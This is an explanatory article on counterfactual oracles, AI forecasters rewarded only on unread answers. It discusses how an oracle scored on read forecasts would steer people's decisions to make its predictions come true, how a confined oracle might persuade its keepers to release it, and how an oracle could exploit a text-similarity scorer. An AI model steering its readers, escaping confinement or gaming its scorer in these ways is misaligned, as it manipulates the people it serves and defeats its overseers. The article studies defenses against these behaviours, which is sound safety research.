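# Counterfactual oracles scored only when their predictions go unseen

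## The problem of a forecast that changes what people come to endorse

A counterfactual oracle is an AI system that answers questions and is scored only on the answers that nobody reads. A random draw usually sends each answer to the people who asked, but occasionally sends it to an automatic scorer that hides it from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and called the hiding of an answer an erasure. People who read a forecast may act on it and so cause or prevent what it predicts, which gives a forecaster scored on accuracy an incentive to influence them. The design is meant to address this problem, which is most severe when the forecast is about what someone would approve of after thinking the matter over.

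### Oracles and the effect of their answers

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its appeal is safety, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had already discussed how people might control and use one. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. They worry about the extreme case, an oracle so capable that it persuades its keepers to release it. An oracle's answers also affect the world in more ordinary cases, even when the forecaster is not especially cunning.

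Traffic is the standard example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that predicts the fastest route home from a concert. Enough drivers take that route to jam the road, which makes the forecast wrong. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning they come true because people read them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run but fails within days because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Opinion polls seem to have a similar but weaker effect. In the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, voters who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it, and there was no sign of a sympathy vote for parties that were losing.

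### Why a score for accuracy rewards influence

Training or paying a forecaster requires scoring each forecast against its outcome. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome does best, on average, by reporting exactly what it expects. A common example is the quadratic score, which penalizes the forecaster by the square of the gap between forecast and result.

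Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. The record will show 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the report and the record. A report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Raising the report to 0.9 to sound confident, or lowering it to 0.5 to hedge, increases the expected penalty to 0.25. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were the gap itself, the forecaster would do best by reporting 1 whenever they thought rain was more likely than not.

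An honest forecast still has an expected penalty of 0.21 because the weather is uncertain. The penalty would be 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a sure thing. A rain forecaster can't reduce that uncertainty, but a forecaster whose predictions reach the people who decide the outcome can reduce it a good deal, because announcing an outcome can make it more certain.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) updates Merton's bank example. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed formula for how readers respond, three forecasts are accurate once published: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The quadratic score gives the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts the same expected penalty, 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to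 prefer the one after which the bank will probably survive. Across all possible forecasts, the lowest expected penalty is 0.054, for a forecast of 100 per cent. That forecast makes the probability of a run about 95 per cent, so it is slightly too high as well as harmful to the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report scores best), there are cases of this kind, in which the best-scoring report differs from the one forecast that would have come true. Under fairly mild assumptions about how smoothly outcomes respond to the forecast, a forecast that is both accurate and short of certainty almost never scores best. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common. Chan (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

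Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a predictor can lower its losses: learning, which fits the world as it is, and steering, which pushes the world towards a state that is easier to fit. The arithmetic shows only that steering improves the score, not whether a given system, trained in a given way, would discover it.

### Forecasting a considered judgement

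A woman has a job offer in another city and is inclined to accept it. She asks an AI system whether she would still approve of the move after a month of thinking about it, talking to her family and visiting the city. She is asking about her reflective endorsement, not whether she will move or whether moving will make her happy. A person's or group's reflective endorsement is what they would approve of after a stated process of thinking, learning and discussion. The process has to be stated because a month of talking with her family may well lead her to a different verdict than a month of working through the numbers alone.

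Suppose the system answers that she is 90 per cent likely to approve. She reads this on the first day, thirty days before she decides. Perhaps she stops looking for objections because the forecast suggests that none will succeed. Perhaps she starts telling friends that the move is more or less settled. On the last day she approves, and the forecast scores very well. A forecast of 10 per cent might have led her to look for reasons to stay, and might have scored just as well.

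Forecasting an eclipse cannot change it, and Merton made the same point about Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return. A rumour that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, but only if it reaches many depositors and enough of them act on it. When the forecast is about a person's considered judgement and that person reads it, their own verdict settles the outcome. Nobody else needs persuading, and no physical fact prevents the forecast from changing the verdict.

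A less obvious difference is that Merton could say his bank was solvent before the rumour, and therefore that the prophecy was false when people first made it. The woman's endorsement has no such independent record to check. Once she has read the forecast, people can observe only the verdict she reaches under its influence, and can never recover the one she would have reached without it.

A forecast can influence her without corrupting her judgment. A forecast from a system that knows her well is evidence of a kind, and a person who reflects well takes evidence into account. If the system predicts that she will regret the move, she would presumably like to know. A verdict she reaches after reading the forecast is therefore not worthless. But the same verdict earns the same score whether she reached it because the forecast pointed her to a good reason or because she gave up thinking.

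The nearest experiments on how strongly forecasts move people concern choices and preferences, not month-long reflection. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, most of them built on a puzzle about two boxes. One box held a dollar and the other held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. The experimenters told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the uncertain box held money only if the AI had predicted they would leave the dollar behind. Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more, but 41 per cent of participants in the first study left the dollar behind, against 26 per cent when a random wheel determined the contents. There was no real predictor and nobody saw a prediction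 before choosing, so believing that a predictor existed was enough to change what people chose.

A later study in the same series comes closer to a self-fulfilling forecast. Participants played five rounds and learned after each what the supposed AI had predicted, but it gave each participant the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people's choices drifted towards the prediction. The rise came mainly from participants who were repeatedly predicted to take both boxes. They had seen the uncertain box turn up empty round after round, so ordinary learning about payoffs may explain much of the rise. Predictions from human experts can also influence choices. In written scenarios modelled on the puzzle, people gave up the sure gain in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's.

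Opinions are probably easier to shift than decisions about cash. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that people often lack a ready-made informed opinion. An opinion still being formed should be easier to influence than a settled one. Preferences can also change within a month. In a longitudinal study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days raised participants' preference for an AI partner in personal conversations from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and lowered their preference for a human one from 82.1 to 76.5. The study did not involve forecasts, so it shows only that brief, repeated contact with an AI can shift the sort of attitude on which an endorsement rests. None of this evidence measures how much a forecast would change the conclusions people reach after a month's reflection,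 but it gives little reason to assume that the effect is negligible.

### From public predictions to unread ones

Economists and sociologists argued about how forecasts affect events long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would prompt activity that invalidated it. In 1948, Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and argued that a public prediction can change events and still be correct. Herbert Simon argued the same for election forecasts that year, requiring only that the result respond to the forecast without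 sudden jumps.

Later work has qualified the optimism. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average after publication, however readers respond. But he also showed that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens.

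That debate is about whether a published forecast can come true. This is the wrong test for the woman with the job offer, because "you will approve" and "you will not" might each come true if published. She presumably wants the oracle to help her see where her own thinking leads, and a forecast that comes true by replacing her thinking does not do that. This makes it appealing to have the oracle predict instead the verdict she would reach if nobody read its answer.

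Two proposals from AI safety research aim at that target. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano suggested that an autonomous system act on its prediction of what a human overseer would have told it, and actually consult the overseer only on rare, random occasions. By September 2016 he had a research project on the idea, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. Armstrong and O'Rourke then applied the same randomness to an oracle's reward, setting it to zero whenever people see the answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connected the two proposals. It also objected that calling Armstrong and O'Rourke's design safe without qualification was wrong, or at least misleading, because training might still produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the current episode.

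Christiano's version already included an early form of forecasting reflection. Because real consultations are rare, the overseer can think for a long time about each one, and Christiano suggested testing whether an AI or a human better predicts "the results of an extended deliberative process". Armstrong later ran a competition for good oracle questions. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved had they done some difficult piece of work themselves, which could include a month of careful thought.

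The scheme may not suit forecasts of reflective endorsement. Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind quantities such as a share price in three months' time, which an outside source will record whether or not anyone has read the forecast. A considered verdict, however, exists only if somebody does the considering. Heitzig (2026) also objects, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, that a forecast for a world in which nobody read it describes the wrong world for the person now reading it.

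The scheme reduces the number of usable predictions, because nobody may use an answer that earns a score. In the woman's case, each scored answer would also require somebody to spend a month reflecting. *Contest*, the announcement of Armstrong's competition, also concedes that people can no longer ask such an oracle any question they like, or hold long discussions with it to clarify terms.

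## Set the score so that influence earns nothing

The benefit of these restrictions is that the oracle earns no more reward for an answer that changes the outcome than for one that doesn't. This depends on the order of events within an episode. A short proof derives it from the reward formula, but the proof requires one strong assumption.

### One episode from question to score

The woman with the job offer begins an episode by asking her question. Formally, the question is a quantity F whose value some procedure will later determine. In her case, F is 1 if she approves of the move after her month of reflection and 0 otherwise. The oracle answers with a number o, which here is a probability. For other questions, F and o could be share prices.

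A random draw then hides the answer with a small probability ε, called the erasure rate. If the answer isn't hidden, the scorer gives the oracle zero and closes the episode before she receives the answer. If it is hidden, an internal system stores it, waits until the month is over, takes the result from a source she named in advance, and computes the score. Nobody ever sees the hidden answer.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), a single-author version of the proposal, explains why it is important to end the episode before anyone reads the answer. It recasts the danger as a problem in cryptography. Alice questions an oracle that knows a secret key. Eve sees every message Alice receives, and if Eve learns the key, she gives the oracle the highest possible reward. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to release the oracle, and Armstrong assumes, as a worst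 case, that the oracle can find one. If the answer goes unread, Eve never sees the key. If Alice reads it, Eve may well see the key, but the episode has already ended with zero reward, and nothing Eve does can change that. This works only if the oracle seeks reward solely within the current episode, which Armstrong lists as an assumption.

The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew that the woman would read this particular answer, every answer would earn zero, so it would have no incentive to be accurate. If it knew that the draw would hide the answer, it would have an incentive to be accurate, but nobody would benefit. The answers people read are useful only because any of them might have been scored. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes an argument that, for the sake of training, the draw should also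 come after the answer and the learner should have no way to foresee it.

Armstrong warns that when a person has to supply the result, as Alice does here, it would take "great discipline" to enter the values dispassionately in an unread episode. Alice must also wait until the oracle has been scored before she asks the same question again, because what she does in unread episodes determines what the oracle answers in read ones.

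### Why the best answer is the unread baseline

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong uses a standard family of such rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

Here g is any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g′ is its slope. The straight line that touches the curve at the oracle's answer o gives the score, which is the line's height at the actual result F. With g(o) = o², the score is 2Fo − o², which is the quadratic penalty −(F − o)² plus F².

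The proof starts by splitting the expected reward according to the draw. If the chance of erasure is ε whatever the answer, then

E(R | o) = ε · E(S(F, o) | E, o) + (1 − ε) · 0

E means an expectation when it comes before a bracket and the erasure when it appears inside one. Episodes in which someone reads the prediction contribute nothing to the oracle's expected reward, so it can raise that reward only by raising its expected score in episodes where the prediction goes unread.

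Each score in the family above is linear in F, so we can find its expected value by replacing F with its average. Let μ = E(F | E, o) be the average result when the oracle answers o and nobody reads the answer. The expected score in an unread episode is then g(o) + (μ − o) · g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o.

The next step needs the assumption that a hidden answer has no effect on the expected result:

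E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

This makes μ a fixed number, the unread baseline. A tangent to an upward-bending curve lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch. The tangent's height at μ is therefore less than g(μ) unless it touches the curve at μ. So the oracle does best by answering o = μ, which is E(F | E).

Without the assumption, μ shifts as the oracle changes its answer, and the proof fails at this step. If μ changes with the answer at rate μ′, the expected score at an accurate answer, where o equals μ, has a slope of μ′ · g′(o). Unless one of those factors is zero, the oracle can score better by moving away from the accurate answer. For a quadratic penalty on a yes-or-no question, g′ is zero only when the answer is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the general form of this condition for published forecasts and call it a knife-edge case. Because it rarely holds,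 the published forecast that scores best is rarely accurate. The same would happen in unread episodes if there were a leak, for instance if a related answer reached the woman during her month of reflection.

Each expectation in the proof is conditional on what the oracle knows when it answers. The equation is a causal claim that, given the same facts, a different hidden answer would not have changed the expected result. This is compatible with the strong correlation an outside observer will see between a good oracle's answers and the results. Heitzig likewise treats an oracle's report as an intervention, not as evidence about what produced it.

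The assumption also covers only the average of F, which is not enough for every scoring rule. The plain quadratic penalty contains F², so an oracle that could make a share price less variable without moving its average would gain from doing so. Armstrong rules this out by assuming the oracle has no influence over F² either. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because F is always 0 or 1, so F² equals F.

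The erasure rate multiplies the whole expected reward, so it does not affect which answer is best. In theory, one erasure in a million gives the same best answer as one in two. The reward for read answers can be any fixed amount, not just zero, but it cannot include a bonus for answers that people liked, because that would give the oracle a reason to please its readers. The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. Under a quadratic penalty, it loses reward only in unread episodes, so an oracle that could bias the draw would do best by making sure that people read its answers.

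### Several answers under one erasure

One erasure can cover many questions. For k questions, Armstrong's reward is

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₖ, oₖ))

Suppose the woman asks whether she would approve of the move, whether her partner would, and what salary she would come to consider enough. A single draw decides whether she sees all three answers or none. Each answer appears in only one term of the sum, so the proof applies to each term separately. But it now needs the stricter assumption that none of the hidden answers affects any of the three results.

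Separate draws would break it almost every time. If each answer had a 10 per cent chance of erasure, the other two would both be hidden in only 1 per cent of the cases where the first was. In the other 99 per cent, she would spend her supposedly uninfluenced month knowing the forecast for her partner, the salary, or both. A shared erasure also yields three scored answers from one period of reflection, which matters when reflection takes a lot of time.

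Armstrong extends the formula to questions that ask which option is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an option and gives a probability, and F is 1 if that option is right. Here g has to rise as well as bend upwards. Suppose the woman is choosing among three jobs, and that after reflection she would favour them with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. With g(o) = o², honest reports on the three jobs have expected scores of 0.25, 0.2025 and 0.0025, so the oracle does best by naming the job she is most likely to favour. The ordinary quadratic penalty would be a bad choice. The expected penalties are 0.25, 0.2475 and 0.0475, so the oracle would do best by naming the job she will almost certainly reject and giving it a probability of 5 per cent, which is honest and well calibrated but useless to her.

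### A forecast of approval, scored both ways

In the example of the single job offer, suppose that the woman's chance of approving of the move is 0.45 if she reads no prediction, and that the oracle can give only three answers, which keeps the arithmetic short. If she reads 0.15, she loses confidence and her chance drops to 0.15. If she reads 0.75, she gains confidence and her chance rises to 0.75. If she reads 0.45, the lukewarm figure puts her off a little and her chance drops to 0.40.

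If the true chance of an event is q and the oracle answers o, the expected quadratic penalty is q(1 − q) + (q − o)². An honest answer, o = q, makes the second term zero but leaves the first unchanged.

| Oracle's answer | Her chance of approving once she reads it | Expected penalty if read answers count | Expected penalty if only unread answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.3375 |
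| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.2425 | 0.2475 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.3375 |

If answers that are read count toward the score, the oracle scores best by answering 0.15. After reading that, a woman who was close to evenly balanced will probably conclude that the move is a mistake. Checking the oracle's accuracy would not reveal this influence, because about fifteen of every hundred women in her position who read 0.15 would go on to approve.

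The answer 0.15 beats 0.75 only because it is further from an even chance and so leaves less uncertainty. If the self-fulfilling answers had been 0.25 and 0.85, the oracle would have scored best by answering 0.85 and persuading her to make the move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that when several forecasts would come true on publication, one that lies between the others never scores best. Heitzig gives the similar case of a startup whose chance of success will match the forecast if the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Heitzig argues that choosing among such answers amounts to making a decision about the founder's world.

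If the oracle is scored only on answers she doesn't read, her chance of approving is 0.45 whatever it answers, and 0.45 has the lowest expected penalty. The answers 0.15 and 0.75 are each 0.30 away from that and have the same expected penalty, so the oracle gains nothing by pushing her in either direction. The honest answer's expected penalty is 0.2475, nearly twice the lowest that an oracle scored on read answers could achieve, so comparing the two systems by average score would wrongly favor the one scored on read answers.

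The reward for read answers has to be constant, because scoring the unread answers as well as the read ones is not enough. If one answer in ten goes unread and the scorer counts them all equally, the expected penalty is about 0.149 for the manipulative answer of 0.15 and 0.243 for the honest answer of 0.45, so the manipulative answer still scores better. In this example, the honest answer would score better only if more than 56 per cent of answers went unread.

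When the woman reads 0.45, her chance of approving becomes 0.40, so the oracle's best answer is wrong about her by five percentage points. That may not matter much to her, but the score doesn't limit the size of this error, because the scorer ignores episodes in which someone reads the prediction.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong tested the design in a small simulation where this error is much larger. An oracle forecasts the profits of 26 imaginary companies, named A to Z. If nobody reads the forecast, a company's profit varies randomly around an expected value b, with a standard deviation of 1. Company A has a b of 23, and b falls by one with each letter, to −2 for company Z. If people do read the forecast, the company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle is a very basic neural network with one hidden layer of 128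 units. In each episode it forecasts the profit of one randomly chosen company, and it learns only from the episodes in which nobody reads its forecast.

If a company would have made 6 with the forecast unread, publishing a forecast of 6 means it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Armstrong remarks that, because 70 and 60 do not add up to 100, the oracle can never be right about a published forecast unless the profit is zero. This is true if the oracle reports the unread profit, but other forecasts can be right. A published forecast f comes true on average if f = 0.7b + 0.6f, where b is the profit if the forecast goes unread. This gives f = 1.75b. For this company, that forecast is 10.5, and publishing it means the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

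An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by forecasting 1.75b. For company A, it would forecast 40.25, and the company would make about that much. An analyst who wasn't trying to influence anyone would also reach 1.75b by repeatedly changing the forecast to match the latest profit. For another company, a forecast of 6 would lead to 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, and eventually 10.5. Unlike the job offer example, this simulation has only one self-fulfilling forecast for each company, so the oracle can't choose between several.

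An oracle scored only on unread forecasts should learn to report b. If it does, its mean squared error in read episodes cannot fall below about 15.5. When a company's forecast of b is published, its average profit is 1.3b, which is 0.3b above the forecast. For company A, the forecast is 23 and the average profit is about 29.9. Squaring these gaps and averaging over the 26 companies gives about 15.0, and random variation in profits adds 0.49. In unread episodes, the error can fall to 1, which is the variance of profits in those episodes.

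Armstrong's plot of the two errors has the shape this arithmetic implies. Training reduces the error in unread episodes, while the error in read episodes never falls below a minimum, which the paper's text doesn't quantify. The formula also explains why the read error starts out smaller. If an untrained network's forecasts are near zero, they miss by about b when nobody reads them but only by about 0.7b when people do, because publishing a forecast lowers the profit towards it. Once a forecast rises above half of b, the read error is larger.

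A simulation like this can confirm that the formula and the code agree, and it gives a sense of how inaccurate an honest oracle may look to its readers. It can't show much more, because Armstrong chose the response to forecasts in advance, made it the same for every company, and trained the network only on profits from episodes in which the forecast went unread, so it could hardly have learned to predict anything else. The response is also unusually convenient for people using the forecasts. Published profits are 1.3 times the forecast for every company, which preserves the companies' ranking, so an investor who wanted only the best one could still identify it. Nobody knows the corresponding formula for a person's considered judgement, and there is no reason to expect it to preserve rankings.

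### The twin diagram

Researchers at DeepMind reached the same conclusion with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and symbols mark a system's decisions and rewards. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) prove that, after any information useless for the decision is deleted from the diagram, a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. In an ordinary oracle's diagram, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. The state of the world therefore meets this condition, and the oracle can control it through its answer.

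They draw the counterfactual oracle as a pair of diagrams, one for each result of a coin flip. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the arrows into the reward disappear. The oracle can then influence the world but can't raise its reward by doing so. If nobody reads the answer, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears instead. The oracle would still score better if the woman's verdict were easier to predict, but its answer can't make it easier.

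*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) combines the two cases in a single diagram called a twin network, which contains two copies of the world with the same background circumstances. The woman reads the answer and is affected by it in the actual copy, while nobody reads it in the counterfactual copy. Only the counterfactual copy has an arrow to the reward, so no chain of arrows leads from the woman's actual verdict to the oracle's reward.

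The twin network shows the same woman in the same month both reading and not reading the answer. A real scorer can observe only one of these in each episode. But because a random draw decides whether she reads the answer, and nothing about her or her circumstances affects the draw, the unread episodes show on average what would have happened in the read ones if she had not read it. If the answer went unread only when she was too busy to look at it, E(F|E) would describe her verdicts when she was busy.

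A diagram can't establish that the influences it omits are absent in reality. Leaving out the arrow from the answer to the world where no one reads it makes the same assumption as E(F|E,o) = E(F|E). The diagrams also describe what would increase reward for a system that pursues it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* calls that reward "a kind of fiction" once training ends and the system no longer receives any, but expects the system to keep behaving as if it were still being rewarded.

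### A version for a plain sequence predictor

Christiano asked whether the oracle needs a reward at all. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replied that a plain sequence predictor is enough. Such a system predicts the next observation in a series, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Call the history so far h, the prediction p and the next observation x. On some occasions the system's operators hide the prediction from everyone and add a marker, e, to the history to record that they have done so. The predictor's task is always to give the best prediction of x on the assumption that e comes next, whether or not it does. Nothing may leak, which Armstrong writes as

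P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. This is stricter than the assumption in the reward version, because it covers the whole range of possible results and not only their average. On the other hand, the draw no longer has to be a secret from the oracle, since the predictor assumes an erasure every time.

Without the marker, a predictor whose answers people read has to find a prediction that is still the best one after they have read it. For the woman with the job offer, both 0.15 and 0.75 qualify. Armstrong points out that people who do not understand the world very well would have no idea where such a prediction might lie. With the marker, the prediction simply describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. Without an explicit marker, a predictor with a causal model of the world can condition on the erasure inside that model. Holtman (2021) builds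 a similar oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*.

Armstrong also suggests running the predictor with and without the marker and comparing the results to gauge how far a prediction could manipulate its readers. In the woman's case, the prediction would be 0.45 with the marker and either 0.15 or 0.75 without it, and the gap of 0.30 would be a clear warning. A small gap would be less informative. If a prediction of 0.45 also came true when she read it, the predictor might settle on 0.45 without the marker. There would then be no gap, even though announcing 0.15 or 0.75 could still change her mind.

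## Write a question that reflection can settle unread

Whether the oracle learns from a reward or from a marker, it predicts what happens after an erasure. Nobody publishes considered judgements the way an exchange publishes share prices, so the people asking must commit beforehand to carrying out a stated process of reflection, called the reflection procedure, if the draw hides the answer. They must also commit to recording the result, called the label, in a form that a machine can score.

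### The commitment behind an unread answer

*Contest* gives an example from research funding. Funders have a million possible AI safety projects and cannot tell which team would do best. They commit that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. Usually they read the answer and take the advice. They hold the lottery only after an erasure, but without it they would have no result to score the oracle's answer against.

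Similarly, the woman with the job offer has to reflect for a month only if the draw hides the forecast from her, because the forecast is scored only in that case.

The oracle's best answer depends on what people will do after an erasure, whatever they have promised. Suppose a city council promises to convene a panel of residents, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't, in which case a clerk enters zero support. If the panel would give a proposal 60 per cent of its votes on average, the oracle's best answer is 48 per cent. If the scorer throws out the episodes without a panel, the best answer is 60 per cent again, provided that the council is no more likely to skip the panel when support is low.

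A council that doesn't get to see its forecast will be tempted to make its decision without weeks of meetings. Hiring the moderators and setting the money aside before asking the question would make the meetings more likely to happen. *Contest* also required entrants to fix the length of the episode and the method of computing the outcome, since the oracle must have its score by the time the episode ends.

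### From ideal reflection to a vote on a date

The council might ask, "Would residents, on ideal reflection, endorse closing the old centre to private cars?" Ideal reflection usually means something like full information, unlimited time and no mistakes in reasoning. Nobody can carry that out, so F never gets a value and no answer receives a reward. If an official instead enters their own opinion of what residents would think, the oracle scores best by predicting that opinion.

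A version that a machine can score might read:

> If nobody reads this answer, the council will draw 300 adults at random from the electoral roll. From 1 March they will spend six weeks considering the proposal to close the old centre to private cars, using the attached briefing and meeting every Saturday in moderated groups of ten. On 12 April each will vote yes or no in secret. What share of the votes cast will be yes?

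The question specifies who reflects, on what material, for how long, and how the clerk turns the result into a number. The briefing must be written before anyone asks the question, or the oracle will also have to predict what the briefing will contain.

Political scientists already run procedures much like this one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, and the four the paper draws on had between 393 and 962 American participants.

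Another procedure may not produce the same result. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from those four polls and had 4,088 Americans chat with AI models. Most discussed the proposals, for about ten minutes, while a control group discussed travel. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chats did not narrow it. An oracle's correct forecast of the change in that gap under one procedure would therefore be wrong for the other.

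A drawback of the rewritten question is that the oracle forecasts the bounded procedure and not the ideal one. Suppose the briefing contains an error about traffic that the oracle can spot but the panel would not. The oracle's best answer is still the vote the panel would cast while believing the error. A panel with better materials and more time would presumably come closer to what residents would endorse on ideal reflection, but the score cannot measure the remaining gap, and the organisers cannot remove it by being careful. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts must choose what goes into the briefing, and that they cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". Anyone who wants to treat the forecast as a guide to ideal reflection needs a separate argument that the panel's vote is good evidence of it.

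### Christiano's coin

Christiano's version, on Arbital, has the same structure but uses the forecast immediately. When an autonomous system needs human feedback on a decision, it first flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001 per cent. On heads, the system gives a human overseer the relevant context and asks for a judgement. On tails, it consults nobody. Either way, it predicts the feedback the overseer would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and acts as though the overseer had given it.

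At that rate, the system consults a person once in 100,000 decisions. A machine that needed feedback every second would need its overseer a little less than once a day. The machine has already acted on its prediction, so the overseer can take time to reflect and give the real answer long after the decision. Christiano notes that a group could replace the overseer, and even imagines a "democracy-in-the-loop", since nobody has to wait for the vote.

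Christiano argues that the machine should sometimes consult someone because the consultation gives the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. A powerful predictor might manage with a purely imaginary experiment, such as what Bob would say if someone had trained him to oversee the machine, but Christiano preferred not to rely on that. There are also two practical reasons to keep the probability of consultation above zero. A weak predictor needs examples, and an overseer whom the machine consults once a century may have forgotten the job. Christiano thought forgetting was a minor worry, because one person could review a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

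Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened under real human oversight. Likewise, if a forecast leads the council to a bad decision, either the oracle misjudged the panel or the panel would have been wrong too. Better training can help only with the first problem. Christiano later proposed research on the second. The grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) includes the task of enabling people to oversee decisions in domains too complex for them to reason about unaided. Three hundred residents with six weeks may be able to judge a traffic scheme, but it is much less clear that they could judge the design of a reactor.

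The coin procedure is weaker than Armstrong's in one respect, because the machine acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads. An overseer who learns what the machine did before giving feedback can roughly infer its prediction, and may be inclined to agree with it.

Christiano proposed using the recorded circumstances of real decisions to test whether an AI or a human better predicts the conclusion of a long deliberation. He had in mind decisions made quickly or under emotional pressure, including those of soldiers, because people in those situations may poorly predict what they would conclude later. If the AI predicted better, he thought the objection to automated decisions would be much weaker.

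### Forecasting work that people would have done

Armstrong's competition, which closed at the end of August 2019, produced several more questions of this type. It offered $350 for the best question to put to a counterfactual oracle. In June 2020, Armstrong awarded that prize to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, for his entries in *Contest*.

In one entry, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear over some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and vote on each other's work. After an erasure, the researchers write posts as usual, and a machine-learning model scores the hidden answer by its similarity to the posts with the most votes. In a more general entry, the oracle predicts the articles in any future publication, such as a newspaper or a journal. In a third, it predicts what a committee will recommend doing next. The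 committee makes that decision after an erasure, and in the episodes where people see the prediction, they carry out the predicted recommendation. Wei Dai remarked that the forum entry was close to Christiano's idea and not very novel.

Reflection is work of this kind. It takes time, people can do it but seldom do as much as they would like, and it can end in something a clerk can file. Wei Dai came close to proposing it in a discussion of another entry in *Contest*, where he suggested that the oracle might instead forecast what a few people would write after a period of ordinary thinking.

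A wrong forecast can still be useful for some questions, though. If the oracle predicts a research post that nobody would have written, the post's argument may still be sound, and a reader can check it. But a forecast of a verdict, such as 60 per cent of the panel voting yes, is useful only to the extent that it is accurate, and a reader cannot check its accuracy by examining the forecast itself.

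### Votes, reasons and missing verdicts

That is a reason to ask for the panel's arguments as well as its vote. A council could check a predicted argument about delivery vans for itself. But text is harder to score than a number, and a machine has to do the scoring, because a person comparing the predicted text with the real text would read the hidden answer. Wei Dai warned that an oracle might write text that exploits weaknesses in the model that judges how similar the two texts are, in which case the designers would need a cruder measure.

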